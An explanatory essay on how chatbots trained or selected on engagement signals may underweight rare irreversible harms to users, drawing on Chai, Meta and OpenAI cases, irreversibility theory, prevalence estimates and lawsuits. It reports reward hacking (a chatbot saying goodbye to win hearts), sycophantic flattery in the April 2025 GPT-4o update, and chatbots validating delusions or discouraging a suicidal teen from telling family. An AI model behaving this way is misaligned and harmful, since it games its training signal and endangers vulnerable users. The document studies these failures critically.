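# Rare irreversible harms to users and chatbots trained on engagement

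## How user reactions become training signals

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies keep adjusting their chatbots after release, based partly on user behavior, such as how long a conversation lasts, whether a person comes back the next day, and whether they press the thumbs-up button under a reply. Measures like these are engagement signals when a company uses them to train a chatbot or to choose between versions.

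Engagement signals cost little to collect, and they come from actual users, whereas paid raters have to guess what users want. But companies mostly average these signals over a very large number of ordinary conversations. A few conversations come shortly before something the user cannot undo, such as a suicide, the loss of their savings or the end of a marriage. To judge whether engagement signals give such outcomes as much weight as the harm to the user justifies, one first has to know how a thumbs-up or a return visit changes what a chatbot writes.

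### Post-training

A newly trained language model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in a second stage called post-training. OpenAI described the two main steps of this stage for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a faulty update that the company had just withdrawn. Engineers first fine-tune the model to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many prompts, this procedure tries to maximize the average reward. Researchers call the chatbot in this setting a policy because training changes its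 rule for choosing replies.

Scoring every reply by hand would be far too slow. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a reply, and they use its score as the reward. In the usual recipe, raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), and training fits the scores so that the formula

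P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Users often react to one reply at a time, by pressing a button or not, rather than comparing two. A reward model for such reactions is usually a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply will get a given reaction, such as a thumbs-up.

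Companies rarely train on a single reward. OpenAI listed several things it tries to take into account, among them whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and it noted that the relative weighting of the rewards shapes the behaviour that results. In its simplest form the total is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The weights on helpfulness and thumbs-up affect which replies training favours. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.6. With no weight on thumbs-up, training favours the frank reply. The two replies tie when the thumbs-up weight is a third of the helpfulness weight. Above that point, training favours the flattering reply, even though the helpfulness weight has not changed.

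### Two ways in

Engagement can influence a chatbot as a reward during training, or later, when the company decides which version to release. Companies usually make that decision with an A/B test, in which they give random groups of users different versions and compare the groups' average behaviour. A common measure is retention, the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day, a week or a month.

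The release decision is easy to overlook because it can influence a chatbot's behaviour even when no user data is used in training. If a company trained only on expert ratings but always shipped the candidate that brought the most people back, its chatbot could still drift over successive versions towards whatever brings people back. Choosing among a handful of finished candidates is much less precise than computing a reward for every reply, but it acts on every difference between the candidates, including those nobody thought to measure.

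### Chai and the continuing conversation

An early documented case comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on user behaviour to avoid the expense of human raters. One labelling scheme counted a reply as good if the user kept talking after it, and as bad if it was among the last before the user stopped. Another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it, and a third used star ratings. The chatbot then drafted four replies at each turn, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This left the underlying model unchanged, but the team described it as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

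In Chai's A/B tests, adding a reward model to a chatbot lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised day-30 retention by more than 30%. In the thirty-day test, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two labels produced the 30% gain in retention. Time spent and return visits are therefore separate quantities, and a company can raise one substantially while barely changing the other.

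The continuation label is also crude, because it treats a person who stops after getting what they needed the same as one who stops out of boredom. Of the replies that users gave star ratings, 84.3% got the full four stars and 1.6% got one. Teaching the reward model to pick out four-star replies had almost no measurable effect on conversation length, while teaching it to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9 to 10%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking excellent ones. In this small example, the rarer, negative reactions were more informative.

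### Meta and the Love reaction

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents the training route in more detail for Meta's general assistant, Meta AI. It uses the Love reaction, a heart that users attach to only about 0.1% of messages. Meta chose the heart partly because of its link to retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations include some adjustment for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but they may largely reflect that people who already like the assistant both give hearts and come back.

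The team trained a reward model on a million replies, raising the share of hearted replies from 0.1% to 10% to give it enough examples of them. They then ran reinforcement learning with three rewards. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on the predicted heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three chatbots this produced answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

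| Result in Han and colleagues | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Meanwhile, the helpfulness score fell 16% and safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural unit, so it is hard to say how much worse the replies were for users. The safety loss is also small, but it was already at its full size at the lower weight, where the other losses were modest.

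Users tend not to react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is right, which plausibly explains why the Love reward model gave some justified refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of the training data brought only marginal improvement, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

The highest weight also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. People often give a heart to end a conversation pleasantly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot with the 0.3 weight began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Both chatbots with a Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

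That is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Chai's continuation label, which rewards replies that keep people talking. Different engagement signals encourage different behavior, and not all of them lengthen conversations. The Love reaction mainly changed tone, making replies more cheerful and adding exclamation marks. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone is often welcome and a user may also be weighing a serious personal decision.

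The same reward model was also useful for choosing releases. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in A/B tests. The researchers proposed using the score to screen new releases, together with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. If a company uses one score for both training and screening, a harm that the score misses during training will also pass that part of the screening.

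### A full development cycle

A second Meta project combined training and release testing in one continuous loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement. The main reward came from a reward model fitted to the judgements of trained raters, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Direct user reactions played a smaller part. Two classifiers, which predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, helped select replies for fine-tuning. The team found reaction data noisy and called its use in reinforcement learning an open research question. In the reinforcement learning it did run, the team kept the earlier conversation fixed and improved only the final reply.

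Meta then based release decisions on seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old. Nie and colleagues measured breadth, which is roughly the average share of days on which a user engages at all, and depth, which is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once during the week. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Candidate versions also had to pass automated safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), and filters rejected unsafe prompts and replies during use.

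These measures can miss rare harms in two ways. The test does not cover anything that happens to a user after the seventh day, and the depth measure excludes anyone who did not engage during the week, for whatever reason.

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. The reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards kept the reward model's win rate below 65%. The A/B test caught this fault because it lowered engagement, so the same measures would not have flagged a fault that raised engagement.

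### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into such a fault after it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was conspicuously sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI said it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

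The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The invented example of the frank and the flattering reply follows the same pattern.

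The release process did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to measure this. It chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

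*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, added detail on the release decision. OpenAI's engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful based on their intelligence and safety scores. Four employees told the reporters that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users. By then, how often users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

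OpenAI says it compares "usage patterns", among other things, in A/B tests, but it doesn't single out return visits. The claim that daily returns counted in HH's favour therefore comes only from unnamed staff, though OpenAI's account doesn't contradict it. The rollback restored a version from March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic, and hundreds of millions of people went on using it.

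It is uncertain how much of the behaviour came from the new reward. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode records two further explanations from staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed to a system message with unintended effects, and Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said OpenAI had incorporated user feedback with too little nuance. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we cannot separate these causes by studying this release alone, so simulated training on only thumbs-up feedback is a useful complement.

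User signals had also shaped GPT-4o before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that training on such signals had greatly increased daily active users, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". In passages of the report quoted by the blogger ziyunli, people involved in the training say the signals came from showing ChatGPT users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and asking which they preferred. Prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

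### OpenAI's defence of return visits

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. The company said that spending less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it considers this a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It added that its interests match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term.

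The argument for training on retention is reasonable up to a point. Users give a thumbs-up seconds after a reply, before they have acted on it, whereas someone who returns after a month has had some chance to find out whether the advice was good. A subscription business also loses money when customers feel badly served. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles people see online, offer a longer record of what happens when companies optimise for retention.

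The experience with HH counts against the argument, at least for short periods. If the four employees are right, daily returns rose for a version that OpenAI soon judged to be worse for its users, so a measure based on return visits would have favored it. HH might have lost users over several months, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, so nobody can know.

Commercial pressure has kept return visits important. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues reported that he believed the company had mitigated the worst effects of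 that approach and could now benefit from it.

### What the companies disclose in 2026

OpenAI made its most explicit commitment of 2026 in January, when it announced that it would test advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", which does not mention return visits. CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law and policy, offered what it called a cynic's reading, in which the company would optimise for retention first and for revenue per user afterwards. That is an interpretation of the wording, not evidence about what OpenAI does. Still, the Chai results show that the distinction between time spent and retention matters in practice, since retention rose a good deal while conversation length hardly changed.

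ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the loss of subscribers remained a problem, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In June 2026, the company presented more frequent use over time as a main finding of *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). But it has not always followed user approval. In February 2026, it retired GPT-4o despite protests from people who were attached to it. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used the model every day.

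OpenAI also learns from users' conversations, in addition to their clicks and visits. Leaked internal documents described by Cox (2026) in *Inside 'Project Lily'* show that people read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve the company's models. A human reader could in principle notice a dangerous conversation that feedback buttons miss.

Much of the information needed for a firm judgement is not public. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave to thumbs data in April 2025 or how much it gives to such data now. In August 2025 it wrote only that it had changed how it uses feedback. It added release checks after the April episode, but it has not disclosed how large a gain in return visits a candidate model needs, or how large a gain would outweigh an objection from its testers. Meta has published far more, but not the underlying engagement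 rates. The practices of three companies also do not show what other developers do.

Across the documented cases, developers use retention to compare versions of a chatbot, but they base rewards on quicker reactions, such as continuing the conversation, a heart or a thumbs-up. Han and colleagues gave the practical reason that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply.

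### The argument in numbered premises

The reported results of the A/B tests in these cases don't include what happened in users' lives. The worry about rare, irreversible harm therefore rests on an argument with several steps, any of which could be wrong.

1. Some outcomes are irreversible: no later action can undo them, or only at very high cost. This adds to their cost, over and above the immediate loss.
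2. Irreversible outcomes occur among the users of chatbots, and chatbots contribute to some of them.
3. The average of user reactions gives these outcomes almost no weight. They are rare, and the people who suffer them may leave no reaction at all.
4. Longer measurement periods do not restore the missing weight. If they did, OpenAI's promise to focus on long-term satisfaction would go a long way towards solving the problem.
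5. Optimising a chatbot for user reactions can raise the risk for some users, even while the average user is more satisfied. Without this premise the signals would merely fail to discourage harm. With it, they can make harm more likely.
6. Nothing else in training or deployment makes up the difference. Meta's safety reward and OpenAI's main reward were both supposed to counterbalance user reactions, and if such measures are sufficient, the argument fails here even if everything before it is true.

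If all six premises hold, then when companies train or select chatbots on engagement signals, irreversible outcomes influence the reward less than their harm to users would justify.

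## What makes an outcome irreversible

The first premise depends on what counts as irreversible. A useful definition has to describe how people could recover from a situation, because taken literally the word covers everything that happens. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough. For example, a couple who spent July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argue that decisions still differ in whether people can repair their consequences. A factory that makes too much of a product one month cannot unmake the batch, but it can make less the next month and lose almost nothing.

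### The strict sense

Reinforcement learning has an exact version of irreversibility. Researchers describe a problem as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. For a chatbot user, the state would be the person's situation in life. An irreversible outcome corresponds to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves once it enters.

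*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, uses a slightly wider definition. It counts a state as absorbing if no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the starting conditions, even if things keep changing. A widow, for example, may move house, change jobs and remarry without ever returning to her earlier situation.

If an agent's risk of entering an irreversible state is ε at each step, its chance of avoiding one for t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, that chance falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. A reversible mishap with the same risk would happen at least as often, but the agent could recover each time.

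Whether an outcome is irreversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. The thesis *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a person who has dropped a glass and has only some glue to mend it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. The robot is stuck, although a person beside it could put the object back.

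The thesis also distinguishes returning to the same state from returning to an equally good one. Cream can't be removed from coffee once it is mixed in, but this doesn't matter to someone who wanted it there. The thesis therefore calls a process irrecoverable only if some states permanently lower the best long-run reward the agent can achieve.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Most real situations can be reversed in some way, and Sunstein suggests asking how much that costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget k if the agent can undo each of its possible results at a cost of at most k.

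Their example is a shopping agent that has put an item in a basket and now places the order. Every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, find the item again and put it back in the basket, which costs 3 in total. If it has shipped, the agent has to return the item before finding it again and putting it back in the basket, which costs 12, so placing the order is not reversible within any budget below 12.

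Even the total of 12 assumes that the item does not sell out before the agent can put it back in the basket. If it does, the search starts again. Canonaco and colleagues call reversal weak if, after every result, some route back may succeed, and strong if a plan guarantees the return. In the shopping example, the agent eventually gets back if it keeps trying and the item does not sell out every time, but the total has no upper limit.

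The degree of irreversibility can also be expressed as a probability. *Learning to Undo* (2025) scores an action by how often the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps. The step limit makes time part of the score, and time matters to people as much as money does. Fisher and Krutilla point out that a felled forest may take centuries to grow back. They add that the new forest may satisfy a casual visitor but not someone who valued the original, much as a good copy of a painting disappoints a collector.

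### Severity, rarity and regret

An outcome can be irreversible, severe, rare or regretted without being any of the others, though people tend to associate these properties. Losing a wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example, is permanent but minor, common and seldom regretted. A bad case of pneumonia is severe, but it is not especially unusual, most patients recover, and they have usually made no choice they could regret. A chatbot's one-off reply in the wrong language is rare, but the user can fix it in seconds. People regret a bad haircut even though it is common and trivial and grows out.

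Suicide is severe, rare and irreversible, and each property causes a different problem for a training signal. Rarity affects how much an outcome contributes to an average, and severity affects how much it should contribute. Irreversibility means that a mistake can't be corrected once someone discovers it.

### Seven hard cases

Suicide is irreversible in the strictest sense for the person who dies, because no amount of money or time can undo it. The family's loss is also permanent, although their lives may become good again in other ways. Someone who survives an attempt may recover fully or live with a lasting injury.

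A person who stops taking a medication can start again, but whether that undoes the harm depends on the drug and on how long the gap lasts. Someone who stops taking hay fever tablets sneezes until they resume, while someone with a transplanted kidney who stops taking anti-rejection drugs can lose the kidney.

Many people who resign in anger find a comparable job within months, and a few get their old one back. Their resignations are reversible with moderate difficulty under the thesis's test, which is whether a person can regain an equally good position. Resigning is close to irreversible for someone whose visa or pension depended on the job.

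A bank can sometimes recover savings sent to a fraudster if it is told within hours, but much less often after that. If the money is gone, a 30-year-old may earn the same sum again, while a 75-year-old probably cannot. The economy loses almost nothing, because the money has only changed hands. Fisher and Krutilla make a similar point about wildlife, where the death of one animal causes little general concern as long as the species can reproduce. In a company's average engagement figures, a new user likewise makes up for one who has gone, so judging harm to users requires looking at the person who bears the loss.

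An apology may repair a friendship that a message ended, but the friend decides whether it does. In Canonaco and colleagues' terms, this is weak reversal at best. Money and effort cannot guarantee a reconciliation, and a new friend does not replace the old one. The friend also bears part of the loss, despite never having used the chatbot.

A delusion held for months is harder to classify. The belief itself is often reversible, since the person may give it up with or without treatment. But the person can't get the months back, and whatever they did during that time, such as spending money or breaking with relatives, has to be assessed separately. While the delusion lasts, the person doesn't see anything wrong, so someone else usually has to start the recovery. The thesis on reward structures models something similar in robots, which cannot correct certain mistakes until an operator steps in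 at some cost.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible results. If a chatbot reassures someone about a lump and they put off seeing a doctor, they may permanently lose the chance to treat a cancer early. A job offer that expires while the user thinks it over is usually a lesser loss, since other offers may come.

### Why acting early has an extra cost

An irreversible decision gives up the value of keeping the choice open until more is known, which economists call quasi-option value. An ordinary calculation of average gains and losses leaves this value out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging, when they did not yet know how much preservation would be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road through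 the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose a chatbot user is thinking of putting their savings into a friend's business. Investing now will bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, with equal chances, and the user cannot get out again. On average it is worth

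½ × 100 + ½ × (−80) = 10.

Waiting a month costs 5, but by then the user will know which result to expect. If the news is good, they invest and gain 100; if it is bad, they keep their money and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 5 = 45.

Investing now looks attractive at +10, but anyone who recommends it has to justify giving up 35. The 10 already fully accounts for the possible loss of 80. The further 35 is given up because an early investor can no longer use the news when it comes.

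The figure shrinks as the investment gets cheaper to reverse. If the user could invest now and pull out after bad news at a total cost of c, investing now would be worth 50 − c/2. At c = 80, this is the original 10. At c = 10, it is 45, the same as waiting. If c is below 10, the user does better to invest now.

Economists disagree about which number to call the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the best immediate choice, a difference of 35. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. Waiting and learning nothing is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so on his definition the quasi-option value is 40. The 40 is what the information is worth to someone who waits, and the 35 is what they gain overall by waiting instead of investing now.

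Both definitions require uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance for the user to learn something while waiting. If no news arrived during the month, waiting would be worth 5 and investing now would be worth 10.

People seem to respond to this consideration. In a laboratory study, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later commit themselves less now. The effect's practical importance varies. The OECD chapter describes a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the cost of committing early came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary difficulties in valuing the forest.

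The first premise needs correcting, because irreversibility adds extra weight only to a decision made before the facts are known. Once the harm has happened, how bad it is depends on the loss itself, including how long it lasts, so adding more weight for permanence would count the same thing twice.

The example also puts every result on a single scale, which suits savings better than a death or a friendship. Sunstein treats losses that don't fit on such a scale as a second meaning of irreversibility. People who mourn something unique do not regard it as equivalent to a sum of money, and a calculation of option value leaves out part of what they have lost.

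### Three objections

Waiting can do permanent damage too. Sunstein writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", because using less fossil fuel, for example, may mean using more nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own. Irreversibility can still guide the choice if the calculation includes losses on both sides. In the savings example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the month's delay costs more than 40. If the delay costs 5 as before but the opportunity may vanish in the meantime, waiting is still better as long as the chance of that is below 70%. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay only when delay does fairly little harm and provides useful information.

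Other critics point to permanent choices that people make freely and are glad of, such as having a child or leaving an abusive partner. The definition doesn't imply that such changes are bad. And staying with an abusive partner may be the irreversible choice, because another month can end in serious injury or death, while someone who has left can usually go back.

Having a child is permanent, but people learn much of what they want to know about parenthood only by becoming parents, and waiting uses up the years in which they can. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for delaying a commitment can disappear when only making it brings new information. Quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open in order to learn more, therefore gives a chatbot no general reason to steer people away from lasting commitments. People also have a right to decide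 for themselves.

The third objection is that irreversibility needs no separate term if every loss and the value of later information are counted correctly. That is correct, and the OECD chapter makes the same point. It describes quasi-option value as the gain from deciding well, which someone who already plans optimally has no reason to calculate. In the savings example, comparing 45 with 10 is enough, and subtracting another 35 from the value of investing now would be a mistake.

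Engagement signals are far from such prices. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice to invest at once does so before the month's news arrives, so the rating reflects the possible loss of 80 and the forgone 35 only as far as the user foresees them. A separate allowance for irreversibility can correct for this, but it should shrink as the other rewards come to reflect later consequences.

### A working definition

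The first premise defines an irreversible outcome as one that later action cannot undo, or can undo only at very high cost. Cost here means the money, time and suffering that undoing the outcome would take from the user, given the help they can realistically get. To undo the outcome, the user must regain what mattered to them about their earlier situation, but they need not restore every detail. An irreversible harm is an irreversible outcome that leaves the person worse off.

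Deciding whether an outcome is an irreversible harm still requires a lot of judgement. Divorce, for example, is not always one, because some couples reunite and many people are happier afterwards. It is an irreversible harm for someone who wanted the marriage to last, whose former partner will not return, and who would have decided differently after a few more weeks.

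## How often such outcomes occur and what chatbots contribute

The second premise is almost certainly right that some chatbot users suffer irreversible harm. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will die by suicide, lose their savings or fall seriously ill in any given week, whatever software they use. Its other claim, that chatbots contribute to such harm, is much harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

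### OpenAI's estimates

The best figures on how often users show signs of danger come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With clinicians' help, the company wrote detailed guides to what conversations with these signs look like, then estimated how common they were among ChatGPT's users in a given week.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per billion |
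|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The last column applies the October 2025 rates to the more than one billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The rates may have changed since. An earlier progress report, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), gave a new user count but no new rates. Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs.

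OpenAI warns that a system searching for rare conversations has to accept some false alarms. These can inflate estimates of how many users are in danger. In a hypothetical example, 500 in every million users are in danger, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Per million users, it flags 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The measured share is then about 0.145%, nearly three times the true 0.05%.

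Underestimates are just as possible. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists and other researchers, point out in their 2026 article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Some clinicians also think OpenAI understates how many people are susceptible. They told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, although most of them will never have a crisis.

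A weekly share is also hard to compare with ordinary health statistics, which usually cover a year. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, which falls inside that range. So we can't tell from the estimate whether ChatGPT users are at more risk than other people. The estimate also doesn't cover what happened to users after the conversation.

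### Clinical records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, for example by strengthening their delusions. That is about 7 in 10,000 patients, but the true number could be much higher because staff wrote about chatbots only when the subject came up. The notes also described patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or for company.

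Single case reports give more detail and show how hard it can be to separate the causes. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, whose replies had validated the idea. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can bring on psychosis by itself.

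### Reported crises and the Raine case

Hill and Valentino-DeVries uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists learn of such cases mostly when someone comes forward, so their count is a poor estimate of the total. OpenAI had no better count for the spring of 2025, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

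The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had signed up for ChatGPT to get help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and in April he took his own life. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. His parents sued that August. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In its answer to the suit, however, it denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

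Both descriptions of the chatbot's behaviour can be accurate. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether he would have lived if it had replied differently.

In other cases the person was already ill. Morrin and colleagues mention a 25-year-old man with earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, who died the same month after ChatGPT had encouraged his anger. An existing illness doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, because the illness may have made him susceptible to replies that would have left most people unmoved. The second premise requires only that some such outcomes would not have happened without the chatbot's replies, even if the chatbot was not the main cause.

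### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

Early in 2026 a California court grouped suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December it contained 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

One of the newer suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted to deepen his engagement, and that it romanticised death after he asked whether he should kill himself. His father told a reporter for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the conversations had convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If the allegations are right, the problem continued after OpenAI's 2025 safety updates.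 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced the suit and two others in October.

In the same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these to the claims that states had recently settled with Meta. A federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself is also going ahead, after a judge declined in April to pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Morrin and colleagues write that the chatbot had at several points appeared to validate the man's belief that his mother was poisoning him. She took no part in the conversations, so her death could not have shown up in any measure of her satisfaction with the product.

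Much of the argument so far is about which law applies. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and the strict rules on defective products cover only products. The National Law Review expects this question and several others to reach the appeal courts before the end of the decade. In an earlier case against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, a judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains the ruling. The ruling did not decide whether the app had caused any harm.

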